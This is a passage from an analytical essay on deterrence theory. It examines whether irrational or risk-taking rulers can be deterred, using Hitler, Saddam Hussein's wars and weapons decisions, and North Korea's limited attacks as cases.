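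Jablonsky concluded that deterrence needs only "a modicum of instrumental rationality", which he thought even the craziest states nearly always have. He quotes the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who considered irrationality a matter of degree and expected subordinates to step in if a leader's decisions became bizarre enough. Subordinates are not a reliable check, though. Some German officers were ready to overthrow Hitler in the late 1930s, but his foreign policy successes weakened their resolve.

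The theory has more trouble explaining why anyone would carry out a threat. The political scientist Frank Zagare shows this in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* with the game of Chicken, in which each of two states can hold back or attack. A state scores 4 if it attacks and the other gives way, 3 if both hold back, 2 if it gives way itself and 1 if they fight. If B attacks, A gets 2 by giving way and 1 by fighting, so a rational A gives way. B can foresee this, so it attacks despite A's threat to fight. To explain a long peace between two such states, a theorist has to suppose that each is rational when it faces a threat and irrational when it makes one. Ellsberg's solution was that even a small chance of retaliation can be enough to deter. Another is for A to persuade B that A isn't entirely rational.

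### The uses of seeming irrational

Schelling noticed that some patients in mental hospitals seemed to cultivate, deliberately or by instinct, attitudes that made them hard to discipline and good at coercion. As Jablonsky recounts, a patient who threatens to cut a vein in his arm unless he gets his way has an advantage over staff who want him unharmed. Small children gain a similar advantage from a reputation for losing control. In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, the London police leave an anarchist alone because he carries explosives and they believe he would blow himself up. He says the explosives would not protect him without that belief.

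Hitler also understood that appearing irrational could be useful. On 23 August 1939 he flew into a rage at the British ambassador, who had brought a note confirming that Britain would honour its guarantee to Poland. A German official recorded that as soon as the ambassador left, Hitler slapped his thigh, laughed and predicted that the British government would fall that evening. The government stayed in office and declared war eleven days later.

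Acharya and Grillo (2015), in *War with Crazy Types*, modelled a dispute in which a leader might be a "crazy type" who behaves aggressively whatever the consequences. If each leader knows that the other is rational, the dispute always ends in peace. But if one suspects that the other may be crazy, a rational leader can gain by pretending to be crazy, and the pretence can lead to a limited war between two rational leaders. A government that calls a ruler undeterrable may therefore give him more reason to pretend. This is risky for him, because an enemy who believes him may strike first.

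### Rational but unreasonable

Keith Payne, who later served in the Pentagon under George W. Bush, argued that a rational leader may still not respond to threats as Americans expect. In *Deterrence in the Second Nuclear Age* (1996), he distinguished rational from reasonable behaviour. A leader is rational if his choices follow from his own aims and beliefs, but outsiders find him reasonable only if they can make sense of those aims and beliefs. In *The Fallacies of Cold War Deterrence and a New Direction* (2001), he wrote that American policy in the Cold War had relied on Soviet leaders being reasonable by Washington's standards, and he doubted that policy could rely on this with later opponents.

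*Tailoring Deterrence* (Faris, 2025) opens in August 1941, when Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, assured President Roosevelt that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later. Faris explains that Japanese leaders believed American policy would ruin their country with or without a war, and thought defeat more honourable than submission. Acheson was right about how the war would end but misjudged how Japan's leaders saw the alternative to fighting.

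Faris also cites Korechika Anami, Japan's war minister in 1945, who opposed surrender even after both atomic bombs and asked whether it would not be wondrous for the whole nation to be "destroyed like a beautiful flower". During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Fidel Castro reportedly encouraged the Soviet Union to launch a nuclear strike on the United States. Che Guevara said afterwards that if the missiles had stayed, Cuba would have fired them all. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy premier, replied that it "isn't worth dying beautifully".

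Anami and Castro seem to have meant what they said, but neither case shows a state that nobody could deter. Anami lost the argument when the emperor decided to surrender. Castro proposed the strike if the Americans invaded Cuba to occupy it, when he would have had little left to lose. The missiles also belonged to Khrushchev, who removed them.

Payne (2026), in *Fundamental Deterrence Challenges and Tailoring*, goes further and calls the idea that a rational opponent is always deterrable a "dangerous misnomer". He argues that a leader also needs enough "space" in his decision-making to back down, which faith, ideology, national honour or personal reasons may deny him. Payne wants American officials to ask whether their warning reaches the person who decides, whether he understands, fears and believes it, and whether he is free to comply. If most of the answers are no, Payne thinks deterrence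 may be the wrong strategy. These questions are useful even to someone who rejects his conclusion that the United States needs a larger and more varied arsenal to threaten whatever each opponent values most.

Mearsheimer has defended nearly the opposite view. The Misesian quotes his book with Sebastian Rosato, *How States Think* (2023), on the "abundant evidence" that states put survival above their other goals. Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 can support either view. A prince of the imperial family wrote of "desperate self-abandonment", which sounds like the kind of leader Payne describes, but he also thought Japan would collapse even without war. A leader who believed that might have gambled on war even if he put survival first.

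### Leaders who miss clear threats

Payne's difficult opponent may understand a threat but care more about something else. The political scientists Robert Jervis, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein worried more about leaders who fail to grasp the threat. In their 1985 book *Psychology and Deterrence*, they distinguished ordinary errors, such as fitting new evidence to old expectations, from motivated bias, which affects a leader who badly needs a policy to work and so persuades himself that it will.

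Lebow's main example was the Argentine junta that seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982. The junta faced a failing economy and mass protests, needed a success and convinced itself that Britain would not fight. If he is right, a clearer warning might have achieved little, because the generals had strong motives to dismiss it. But Britain's signals had been poor. A year earlier it had announced that it would withdraw its naval patrol ship from the area, so generals with no domestic troubles could also have concluded that Britain would not fight.

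In Stein's study of Egypt's 1973 attack on Israeli forces, Israel, which was trying to deter Egypt, made the greater misjudgement. Sadat knew that Israel had the stronger army, but he felt that he couldn't leave the Sinai in Israeli hands, and he went to war for political gains that did not require a military victory. Jablonsky writes that the Israelis failed to see the attack coming because they could not imagine starting a war without a prospect of winning it.

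The journal *World Politics* published a debate on this work in January 1989. Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, found the psychologists' case studies impressive as history but denied that they refuted the theory or offered a proper replacement. The studies mostly covered crises, so they left out many occasions when a threat had worked so well that no crisis occurred. They added that the theory concerns what leaders do, not how they reason. They wrote that the tennis player Steffi Graf played as if she were doing rapid calculations in physics, and that a leader can likewise behave as if he had weighed costs and probabilities.

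Lebow and Stein replied in the same issue, in *Rational Deterrence Theory* (1989), that deterrence theorists usually assume much more than this. They said the theorists assume a would-be attacker who calculates well, gambles for gain, has no domestic constraints and knows whether he is the challenger or the defender. They found that such gamblers were relatively uncommon, and that leaders sometimes calculated much as the theory describes but acted in ways it did not predict.

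The basic theory needs only a version of the first assumption. If a leader would lose power at home by backing down, the inequality can account for that by assigning a low value to holding back. But an analyst who chooses these values after the event can make the theory fit any war or any peace, and can't use it that way to predict either. Predicting what a particular leader will do requires finding out what he wants and fears. Lebow and Stein agree with Payne on this, and Achen and Snidal's defence of the theory doesn't remove that need.

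### Rulers who expect to lose

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, often what they already have. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to take risks when choosing between losses.

A ruler who can have 50 for certain or an even chance of 100 will probably take the 50. If he must choose between losing 50 for certain and an even chance of losing 100, he will probably gamble. In each case, both options have the same average result. According to the theory, he gambles over losses because each further loss hurts less than the one before. If a loss of 100 feels only one and a half times as bad as a loss of 50, he will gamble as long as the chance of losing 100 is below about 67%, even though a 60% chance means an average loss of 60, which is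 more than the certain loss of 50.

Now suppose this ruler faces a sure loss from foreign pressure and could attack to escape it. He loses nothing if the attack goes unpunished and 100 if it is punished. The chance of punishment needed to deter him depends on the size of the sure loss.

| Certain loss if he holds back | Chance of punishment needed if he weighs losses in proportion | Chance needed if larger losses hurt less and less |
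|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | about 26% |
| 50 | 50% | about 67% |

Pressure therefore makes him harder to deter. Most of the effect doesn't depend on prospect theory, because even a perfectly rational ruler has less reason to hold back when doing so would leave him worse off. The psychology adds about 16 or 17 percentage points in both rows. In the summer of 1941, the United States cut off Japan's oil to restrain it, but the embargo helped convince Japanese leaders that waiting would weaken their position. Sanctions meant to make a ruler give up his weapons can likewise make it harder to deter him from using them.

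The prediction depends on the reference point, which outsiders can't observe directly. *Prospect Theory in International Relations* lists among the theory's findings that people overvalue what they possess. A state that has seized land may soon see returning it as a loss, while the previous owner still considers the land its own, as Egypt did with the Sinai six years after losing it. Both governments may then take large risks to avoid a loss, which is another reason compellence is harder than deterrence.

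McDermott's *Risk-Taking in International Politics* applied prospect theory to four American foreign policy cases. One was Jimmy Carter's attempt in April 1980 to rescue the hostages in Tehran. The plan was complicated, and it failed in the desert before the rescuers got near the city. Carter was hardly reckless, so gambling to escape a loss isn't limited to rogue rulers.

*Who takes risks?*, a study based on risk questionnaires and personality tests given to 126 people, notes that prospect theory consistently fails to predict the behaviour of a third or more of experimental subjects. The theory is therefore a weak basis for forecasting what a particular head of state will do, especially since few dictators have ordinary temperaments.

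### Daring or badly informed

A leader who appears to love risk may believe there is little. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which the Versailles treaty required Germany to keep demilitarised. His generals were alarmed because France's army was far stronger, but Hitler doubted that France had the will to fight. Jablonsky writes that Hitler argued that the risk was negligible, not that the prize justified it. Two days later, after a warning that the French might respond, the German army's commander asked to withdraw from the main cities. Hitler discounted the warning, and France did not attack.

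Payne lists the Rhineland among cases where a leader apparently did not feel free to back down. A better explanation is that Hitler thought punishment was unlikely, and he was right. In August 1939 he judged Poland similarly, telling his commanders that the "men of Munich" would not take the risk, but this time he was wrong.

Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 also followed from bad information, at least by his own account. He later said that he would have called anyone "completely mad" who told him the Russians had 10,000 tanks, and that he would not have invaded if he had known how large their forces were. This was a convenient excuse once the invasion had gone badly, but German intelligence had in fact underestimated the Soviet army.

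False information can also help deterrence. Hitler, whom Dror treated as the model of craziness, seems to have been deterred from using gas on the battlefield partly because German intelligence wrongly believed that the Allies were ahead in chemical weapons. German scientists had in fact developed tabun, a nerve gas that could get through every known gas mask. Hitler generally opposed using gas in battle and worried about retaliation. As his armies retreated, he forbade them to blow up their chemical dumps in case the Allies mistook the explosions for an attack. His regime did use gas to murder millions of people who could not retaliate. Jablonsky admits that Hitler's motive for not using it in battle is a matter of conjecture, since he had been gassed himself in 1918.

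### Strange aims or irrationality

Outsiders usually call a ruler irrational when he does something that looks self-defeating. Jablonsky calls the Holocaust "profoundly irrational" as a way of fighting a war, because the Nazi regime used scarce trains to carry Jews to extermination camps while its armies were desperate for supplies, and killed thousands of skilled metalworkers from Polish arms factories. It was irrational for anyone whose main aim was to win. But if Hitler cared as much about murdering Jews as about winning, the policy was consistent with his aims, though no less evil. The policy alone doesn't show whether he was acting irrationally or rationally pursuing both aims.

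Evidence from before a ruler acts can help show whether he is irrational or has strange but consistent aims. Hitler set out his racial aims and his plans for conquest in the east in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s, so nobody has to invent them afterwards to explain what he did. A ruler with strange but consistent aims should want much the same things from year to year, and should do less of something when it means giving up more of what he values. He should also learn from failure, as Hitler did when he turned to legal means of winning power after his coup attempt failed in 1923. If a ruler's aims changed for no visible reason, and neither threats nor offers ever affected his conduct, the case for calling him irrational would be much stronger.

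Records of what a leader privately expected are especially useful. If he thought punishment was likely and went ahead anyway, the explanation lies in his aims, his taste for risk or his fear of what would happen if he waited. If he expected no punishment, he was either misinformed or fooling himself. To tell which, a historian needs to know what warnings reached him and how he treated the people who brought them.

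Governments seldom have records of a ruler's private discussions while he is alive. They usually have to judge him by his speeches, which may be insincere, and by his treatment of people who can't hit back, which reveals more about his aims than about how he responds to threats. Iraq is unusual because American forces captured Saddam Hussein's files, including recordings of his private meetings, after the 2003 invasion.

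## Iraq under Saddam Hussein

After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team headed by Charles Duelfer, searched Iraq for WMD and questioned the officials who had run the country. The group concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), part of what became known as the Duelfer report, that Saddam so dominated his government that Iraq's strategic intent was "his alone". Iraq is therefore a good case for testing claims about how one ruler responds to threats.

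The prisoners had reasons to lie. Many feared prosecution, and some blamed people who were dead or abroad. The recordings of Saddam's meetings, some of which historians published in *The Saddam Tapes* (2011), are better evidence because he was speaking before he knew the outcome. He may sometimes have been performing for his subordinates, however.

### The invasion of Iran

In 1975 Iraq ceded half of the Shatt al-Arab waterway to Iran so that the Shah would stop backing Kurdish rebels in Iraq. Pollack counted the 1974 campaign against the Kurds among Saddam's near-disasters, but it ended when Iraq gave way to a stronger neighbour.

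By 1980 Iran looked much weaker. The revolution had disrupted its army and ended American support, while its new rulers urged Iraq's Shia and Kurds to revolt and tried to assassinate senior Iraqi officials. Saddam invaded on 22 September. Mearsheimer and Walt describe this as a limited war for border territory, fought against a serious threat at a good moment. *Deterrence and Saddam Hussein* (Schneider 2009), a study for the US Air Force, adds that Saddam probably feared an Iranian attack within a year or so, once Iran was better organised, which would make his invasion a preventive attack.

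The Iran-Iraq War lasted eight years, caused over a million casualties and cost at least $150 billion. Saddam had badly misjudged how hard Iran would fight. But no outside power had threatened to punish him for invading, so his decision to invade is better evidence about his judgement than about whether threats could stop him.

### Gas against Iranians and Kurds

Iraq used chemical weapons extensively against Iranian troops, and in March 1988 its aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of people. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam believed that gas had halted Iran's ground offensives and that missile attacks on Tehran had broken Iran's political will. His vice president, Taha Yasin Ramadan, also believed that gas had saved Iraq in the ground fighting.

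Saddam's use of gas gives some support to the White House's claim that rogue states saw WMD as "weapons of choice". It also fits Mearsheimer and Walt's point that he gassed only people who couldn't retaliate in kind. No foreign government seriously punished him for it, and he may have expected that.

The regime's response to the uprisings of March 1991 is less familiar but shows more about how it weighed the risk of using chemical weapons. The Gulf War had just ended, all but two of Iraq's provinces were in revolt, and American troops were still in the south of the country. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of military industry, ordered his officials to prepare VX, a nerve agent, for use against the rebels. The officials had none ready, so he asked for mustard gas, which they ruled out because it lingers and coalition forces might detect it. They settled on sarin, and helicopters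 dropped perhaps 10 to 20 sarin bombs on Shia rebels around Karbala. Most probably failed because they were designed for fast aircraft at high altitude. The regime then switched to tear gas.

Using nerve gas so close to an American army was an enormous risk, and it shows how far the regime would go when it feared overthrow. But it chose the gas partly by considering what the Americans would find, so it still took the chance of punishment into account.

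### The invasion of Kuwait

Saddam thought the Gulf states owed him for holding back Iran. Kuwait refused to lend Iraq $10 billion or cancel its war debts, and it pumped more oil than its quota allowed, which pushed down the price of Iraq's main export. In July 1990 the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam that Washington had "no opinion on the Arab-Arab conflicts". The State Department added that it had no special commitment to defend Kuwait. Mearsheimer and Walt call this a green light in effect, though perhaps not in intention. They argue that nobody had tried to deter Iraq before it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, so the invasion wasn't a failure of deterrence.

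*Saddam Hussein and the US Origins of the First Gulf War*, a paper in Colorado College's repository, disputes this. Drawing on captured Iraqi documents, it argues that American indulgence never made Saddam complacent. According to the paper, he knew the United States would respond quickly and forcefully, and he saw the invasion as the start of a great struggle between the West and the Arabs.

The two accounts imply different mistakes. If Glaspie misled Saddam, he underestimated the chance of punishment, and a clear warning might have stopped him. If Saddam expected a fight, he underestimated how much he would lose, and a warning might have achieved little. One of his former secretaries told the Iraq Survey Group that after the war with Iran Saddam was "intoxicated with conceit" and thought himself unbeatable, which would explain why he underestimated his losses. Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister,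 said he had opposed the invasion but couldn't talk Saddam out of it.

Saddam's refusal to leave Kuwait is harder to defend. By mid-January 1991, 28 countries had sent forces, the UN had authorised war after 15 January, and Congress had voted for it. Mearsheimer and Walt reply that retreat might have weakened Saddam's hold on power, that many Western experts expected the Iraqi army to put up a formidable defence, and that the coalition might have broken up in a long war. Schneider thinks Saddam was betting that Iraq could bear casualties longer than the United States could. Such bets are fairly common. In a RAND study Schneider cites, the weaker side started 17 of 76 conflicts between 1816 and 1974.

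After about a month of bombing, Saddam offered to withdraw, but the United States insisted that his army leave its equipment behind, and he refused. In February 2003, Mearsheimer and Walt wrote in *Keeping Saddam Hussein in a Box* that Iraq had "never gone to war in the face of a clear deterrent threat". That is true only in a narrow sense, because the threat in January 1991 was meant to force him out of Kuwait rather than deter an attack. He still chose a war with the United States that he could have avoided by withdrawing, and that choice is the best evidence for Pollack's phrase "unintentionally suicidal".

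### The warnings of January 1991

On 9 January, Secretary of State James Baker met Aziz in Geneva and tried to give him a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam. Press Secretary Fitzwater released the text three days later (*Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter*, 1991). Bush demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait and warned that Saddam and his country would "pay a terrible price" if Iraq committed any of three further acts.

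| What Bush demanded | Type of threat | What Iraq did |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw completely from Kuwait | Compellent | Stayed until the coalition drove it out |
| No use of chemical or biological weapons | Deterrent | Used none against the coalition or Israel |
| No destruction of Kuwait's oil fields | Deterrent | Set fires throughout the oil fields |
| No terrorism against coalition members | Deterrent | Ordered attacks, which largely failed |

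Aziz refused the letter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Eases Up on Timing for a Full Pullout*, he complained that it did not address Saddam with proper respect. It isn't clear that Saddam ever read it.

Many American officials later credited the warnings with keeping Iraq from using chemical weapons in the war. The political scientist Scott Sagan doubted this in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (2000), pointing out that Iraq went ahead with two of the three acts Bush had said he would not tolerate. A single warning about three acts can't by itself explain why Saddam refrained from only one of them. He may have thought Washington was much more likely to carry out the threat if he gassed American soldiers than if he burned oil wells. Or he may have held back for reasons unrelated to the warning.

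### Why Saddam didn't use his chemical weapons

The best-known explanation for why Saddam did not use chemical or biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War is that he feared a nuclear attack. President George H. W. Bush had privately ruled out a nuclear attack in December 1990, even if Iraq used them, but he kept his public position vague. James Baker, the secretary of state, later wrote that he had deliberately left Tariq Aziz, Iraq's foreign minister, with the impression that nuclear retaliation was possible. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander, told reporters that if Saddam used such weapons "the rules of this campaign will probably change". The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, suggested that Israel might retaliate with unconventional weapons.

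Wafic al-Samarrai, who had headed Iraqi military intelligence, later said that he and others told Saddam "very clearly" that the Americans would answer chemical weapons with nuclear ones. Aziz and other officials gave UN inspectors a similar explanation in 1995. Mearsheimer and Walt relied on this testimony, but Sagan was suspicious of it because posing as the victim of nuclear threats could win Iraq sympathy abroad. It also gave the regime a more dignified story to tell its commanders, since the leaders could claim they had acted to save the Iraqi people from a nuclear holocaust, not to protect themselves.

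Those leaders had good reason to worry. Baker told Aziz that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, America's objective would include "the elimination of the current Iraqi regime". Unlike the nuclear hints, this threat was not a bluff. On 15 January Bush signed a secret directive, described by the National Security Archive, that made Iraqi use of WMD a reason to seek Saddam's removal.

Buch and Sagan (2013), in *Why Saddam never used chemical arms*, doubt that this threat worked either. Baker had already threatened regime change if Iraq stayed in Kuwait, so Saddam had reason to expect it whether or not he used gas. Saddam told his interrogators that he hadn't known Baker's threat concerned chemical weapons. This may be true, but it contradicts al-Samarrai's account of how clearly his officers had warned him.

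A recording from the days after the Geneva meeting is more informative than either man's recollections. Saddam asked Hussein Kamil and his air force commander whether the chemical and "germ" warheads were ready. He named Riyadh, Jeddah and "all the Israeli cities" as targets. He also planned to tell the units to take the order to attack from someone else if they stopped hearing his voice. Asked when they would use the weapons, he said "only in the case we are obliged".

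Buch and Sagan conclude that Saddam was saving his weapons of mass destruction (WMD) as a last resort, to keep the coalition out of Baghdad and to deter an American or Israeli WMD attack. Duelfer similarly wrote that Saddam had ordered his commanders to use WMD if necessary to protect the capital (PBS, 2004). In captivity, Saddam said that Iraq had not used them in 1991 because its sovereignty was not threatened, and that people would have called him "stupid" if he had.

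Practical problems may also have played a part. Coalition bombing disrupted Iraqi supplies and communications, and according to the FAS account of prisoner interrogations, senior officers said their divisions had never received chemical munitions, though most of them still thought Saddam was afraid of how Bush would react. Kamil assured Saddam on the tape that there were no "operational problems", but giving Saddam bad news was usually risky, and the sarin bombs dropped in March mostly failed. These problems help explain why Iraq didn't gas coalition troops. They explain its restraint towards Israel less well, because Iraqi missiles with conventional warheads reached Israeli cities.

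The National Interest's *If Israel Attacks* attributes Saddam's decision not to use chemical warheads against Israel to a secret warning, given at a meeting in England, that if one hit Israel, an Iraqi city would be turned to ashes within forty minutes. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, tested a wide range of explanations against captured Iraqi records and concluded instead that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role. Either way, Israel's nuclear arsenal did not stop Saddam from firing missiles at the country, though it may have influenced his choice of warhead.

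The last-resort explanation has the best evidence, because it rests on what Saddam said at the time. If it is right, the nuclear hints deserve much less credit for his restraint, but it doesn't show that he was indifferent to retaliation. Using gas early risked provoking the march on Baghdad that he was keeping the gas to prevent. He seems to have been protecting his regime, much as Mearsheimer and Walt would expect. Under the same plan, a coalition advance on Baghdad might have set off chemical and biological attacks on several cities.

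Saddam thought his plan had worked. He told his advisers that Iraq had won because the Americans stopped fighting after its army left Kuwait, and Duelfer found that Iraqi leaders gave their WMD much of the credit. They probably overestimated the weapons' role, since the UN had authorised a war to free Kuwait and Bush had other reasons to end it there. But their belief gave Saddam more reason to want WMD.

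### The retreat of 1994

In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait again, apparently to force the UN to change its weapons inspections. The UN issued a new warning, the United States reinforced its troops in Kuwait, and Saddam quickly pulled back.

Pollack listed this episode among the adventures that nearly destroyed Saddam, while Mearsheimer and Walt cite it as proof that threats worked on him. Both can be right, because threatening Kuwait three years after losing a war over it was reckless, but he retreated when the American threat was clear and troops were there to back it up. Nobody knows whether he would have invaded if the troops hadn't come, so the episode is weaker evidence for deterrence than it first appears, though it does suggest that he had learned something from 1991.

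### A bomb for a long war

The captured records support the hawks most strongly on why Saddam wanted a nuclear weapon. On 27 March 1979, a few months before he became president, he described a future war with Israel to senior members of his Baath party (Brands 2011, *The Israel Factor and the Iraqi Nuclear Program*). Under his plan, Iraq would get a bomb from "our Soviet friends" to cancel out Israel's nuclear threats, then fight a "patient war" to take back the land Israel had captured in 1967, one metre at a time. He said the bomb would "guarantee the long war that is destructive to our enemy".

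In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, Brands and Palkki (2011) found that through the late 1970s and early 1980s, Saddam expected nuclear weapons on both sides to confine a war with Israel to conventional arms. He thought Iraq and its Arab allies could then wear Israel down with their larger populations and economies. Brands and Palkki acknowledge that he also wanted the bomb for security, but they think its main attraction was offensive.

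Saddam's plan is the danger that Pollack described, on a far larger scale than Kargil. It also counts against Mearsheimer and Walt's view that he wanted a bomb mainly to stop Washington from overthrowing him. But Saddam was assuming that nuclear deterrence works. He expected the fear of retaliation to restrain Israel while he fought a conventional war.

The plan should be read with some caution. Baath officials would have expected fierce talk about Israel, and it was unrealistic to think Moscow would supply the bomb when it had refused one to China. Saddam's priorities also changed. By the 1990s, according to the Iraq Survey Group, senior Iraqis generally ranked Iran as their main enemy and Israel as a more distant second.

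### Bluffing Iran and misreading Washington

Iraq's WMD were essentially gone by the end of 1991, destroyed by the war, by UN inspectors and by Iraq itself. After that, Saddam mainly wanted to get UN sanctions lifted while keeping the knowledge needed to rebuild the weapons. The Iraq Survey Group found no written plan for rebuilding, but his officials understood that he intended to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

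Saddam could have tried harder to prove that the weapons were gone. FBI agent George Piro questioned him for months in 2004. According to Piro's summary of his answer, quoted in The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest*, he was more worried about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about what the United States would do if he kept inspectors out. RFE/RL reported that Duelfer similarly concluded the ambiguity was deliberate and aimed mainly at Iran. The ambiguity was thorough enough that many senior Iraqi officers weren't sure until late 2002 whether Iraq had WMD.

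Saddam was therefore practising deterrence himself, against Iran, and his bluff helped to bring on an attack by a much stronger enemy. The bluff can't be the whole explanation, because he let inspectors return in November 2002 and declared that he had no WMD. By then few people in Washington believed him. Years of concealment had made an honest declaration hard to distinguish from another lie. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer called this problem the "cheater's dilemma" in a 2020 article. Saddam had made it worse by destroying some weapons without UN supervision. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle 2009) notes that he admitted this was a mistake. Steve Coll suggests in *The Achilles Trap* (2024) that Saddam also assumed the CIA was good enough to know he had no WMD, so he took the American accusations for a pretext and saw little point in disproving them.

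Saddam also misjudged what Washington would do. Fox News (2015) reported that he thought Iraq could "absorb" another American strike, and the FBI says he admitted "initially miscalculating President Bush". The US military's Iraqi Perspectives Project, which drew on captured papers and interviews with Iraqi commanders, reported in 2006 that he expected France and Russia to prevent an invasion.

The people around Saddam did little to correct these errors. Ramadan told the Iraq Survey Group that he couldn't convince Saddam an attack was coming, and added, "I didn't try that hard." In late 2002 Saddam's son Qusay assured him that Iraq was ten times more powerful than in 1991. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister for military industry, said it was a hundred times weaker. Saddam said nothing, and Qusay was angry at being contradicted. Pollack's claim about frightened advisers is well supported. He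 used it to argue that Saddam would start a war, but in 2003 the advisers' fear left Saddam unprepared for a war that the United States started.

### What the CIA told Congress

In October 2002, as Congress debated whether to authorise the war, senators asked the CIA what Saddam was likely to do with his weapons. The CIA (2002) declassified part of its answer in a letter sent in the name of its director, George Tenet. The agency judged that Baghdad "for now" appeared to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States with conventional, chemical or biological weapons. If Saddam decided he could no longer deter an American attack, it wrote, he would probably become much less constrained.

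The letter included an exchange from a closed hearing. Senator Carl Levin asked how likely Saddam was to start an attack with WMD if he did not feel threatened. A senior intelligence official thought the likelihood was low "in the foreseeable future, given the conditions we understand now". When Levin then asked how likely Saddam was to use chemical or biological weapons in response to an American attack, the official said, "Pretty high, in my view."

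Mearsheimer and Walt overstated the disagreement when they wrote that Tenet had flatly contradicted the president. The CIA also warned that Saddam would become more likely to use WMD "for blackmail, deterrence, or otherwise" as his arsenal grew, and it reported a decade of contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Investigators later found no credible evidence that the two had worked together, and Saddam told the FBI that Osama bin Laden was a fanatic who couldn't be trusted.

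The letter's central point matches the 1991 recording, which the CIA did not yet have. In 1991 Saddam planned to keep his worst weapons until his regime was about to fall. When the regime was about to fall in 2003, he had no such weapons to use.

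## North Korea under the Kims

Unlike Saddam Hussein, North Korea's leaders acquired a nuclear weapon. The country tested its first in October 2006, after being hostile to the United States for decades without one. Kim Il Sung ruled from 1948, his son Kim Jong Il from 1994 and his grandson Kim Jong Un from 2011.

Kim Il Sung started his one full-scale war when he had some reason to think the United States would stay out. In June 1950, with Stalin's approval, he invaded South Korea. American combat troops had left a year earlier, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson had publicly described a defensive line in the Pacific that excluded Korea. Washington intervened anyway, and the war killed at least two million people before the 1953 armistice left the border close to where it had been. The United States then signed a defence treaty with South Korea and kept troops there, and North Korea has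 not invaded since.

### Attacks that stopped short of war

It has carried out many smaller attacks, and the best-known ones stopped well before a war.

| Attack | Killed | Response | Where Pyongyang stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of the USS Pueblo, January 1968 | 1 American | Carriers and aircraft sent, then 11 months of talks | Freed the other 82 crew for a signed apology |
| Shooting down of an EC-121 spy plane, April 1969 | 31 Americans | Warships sent, flights resumed with escorts | Left the escorted flights alone |
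| Axe killings at Panmunjom, August 1976 | 2 Americans | A large show of force | Stood aside and expressed regret |
| Rangoon bombing, October 1983 | 21 people, mostly South Korean officials | Burma broke off relations, Seoul did not retaliate | Denied it, and proposed talks three months later |
| Sinking of the Cheonan, March 2010 | 46 South Korean sailors | Seoul cut off most trade | Denied it |
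| Shelling of Yeonpyeong, November 2010 | 4 South Koreans | South Korean guns fired back | Ceased fire after about an hour |
| Landmine crisis, August 2015 | None, but 2 South Korean soldiers maimed | Propaganda broadcasts and artillery fire | Expressed regret and ended its alert |

In January 1968, 31 North Korean commandos tried to kill South Korea's president in Seoul. Two days later, North Korea seized the Pueblo, an American intelligence ship. The United States was fighting in Vietnam and didn't want a second war. An American general eventually signed an admission of spying after disowning it aloud. When North Korean fighters shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance plane the following year, President Nixon considered bombing an airfield but decided against it.

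Washington answered the axe killings more firmly. North Korean soldiers had beaten two American officers to death in a dispute over trimming a poplar tree at Panmunjom, in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. Three days later, American and South Korean engineers cut the tree down while B-52 bombers flew nearby and an aircraft carrier waited offshore. The North Korean soldiers who came to watch did nothing, and Kim Il Sung sent a message of regret the same day. The show of force probably worked partly because Kim could give up a tree without endangering his rule.

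North Korea also backed down after shelling Yeonpyeong, a South Korean island near the disputed sea border. It had blamed the shelling on a South Korean artillery drill, and it threatened a deadlier attack if South Korea held another. South Korea held one a month later, and North Korea announced that the drill wasn't worth responding to. In 2015 Kim Jong Un gave South Korea 48 hours to turn off the loudspeakers broadcasting propaganda across the border. The deadline passed without an attack, and the two sides settled the dispute in talks.

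The victims of these attacks also held back, because about half of all South Koreans live in or around Seoul, within range of North Korean artillery. Suppose that bombing a naval base in revenge for the sinking of the Cheonan, a South Korean warship, carried a 2% chance of a war that killed 100,000 people. The expected death toll would be 2,000, more than 40 times the number who died on the ship. Pyongyang could exploit this restraint as long as each attack was small and ended before its enemies had settled on a response, and denying responsibility also helped.

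But North Korea didn't always keep the risk low. The Rangoon bomb missed South Korea's president, Chun Doo-hwan, only because he was running late, and it killed four of his ministers. Chun then restrained officers who wanted to bomb the North. If he had been killed, his successor might not have restrained them. In 1987 North Korean agents blew up a South Korean airliner with 115 people on board. These attacks were reckless, and they didn't lead to war partly because of luck and the restraint of others.

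North Korea sent 3,693 armed agents into the South between 1954 and 1992, a fifth of them in 1967 and 1968, according to a 2007 chronology by Hannah Fischer of the US Congressional Research Service. So the most violent period came decades before the North's first nuclear test. The two attacks of 2010 came about four years after that test and could suggest that nuclear weapons made the regime bolder, but it had plainly been willing to kill without them.

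Attributing incidents to North Korea is still difficult. In September 2026 an explosion in the DMZ wounded three South Korean officers. Seoul concluded that a North Korean mine had very probably caused it (Ahn, 2026, *Seoul says DMZ blast was highly likely caused by North Korean mine*). Pyongyang denied responsibility in a letter to the UN Security Council. Heavy rain can move mines, so the explosion may not have been a deliberate attack even if the mine was North Korean.

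### Whether a failing regime would gamble

The political scientists Victor Cha and David Kang disagreed about what this record meant for the future in their joint book *Nuclear North Korea*, first published in 2003. In the later edition (Cha and Kang 2018), Cha's opening chapter is called "Weak but Still Threatening" and Kang's is called "Threatening, but Deterrence Works".

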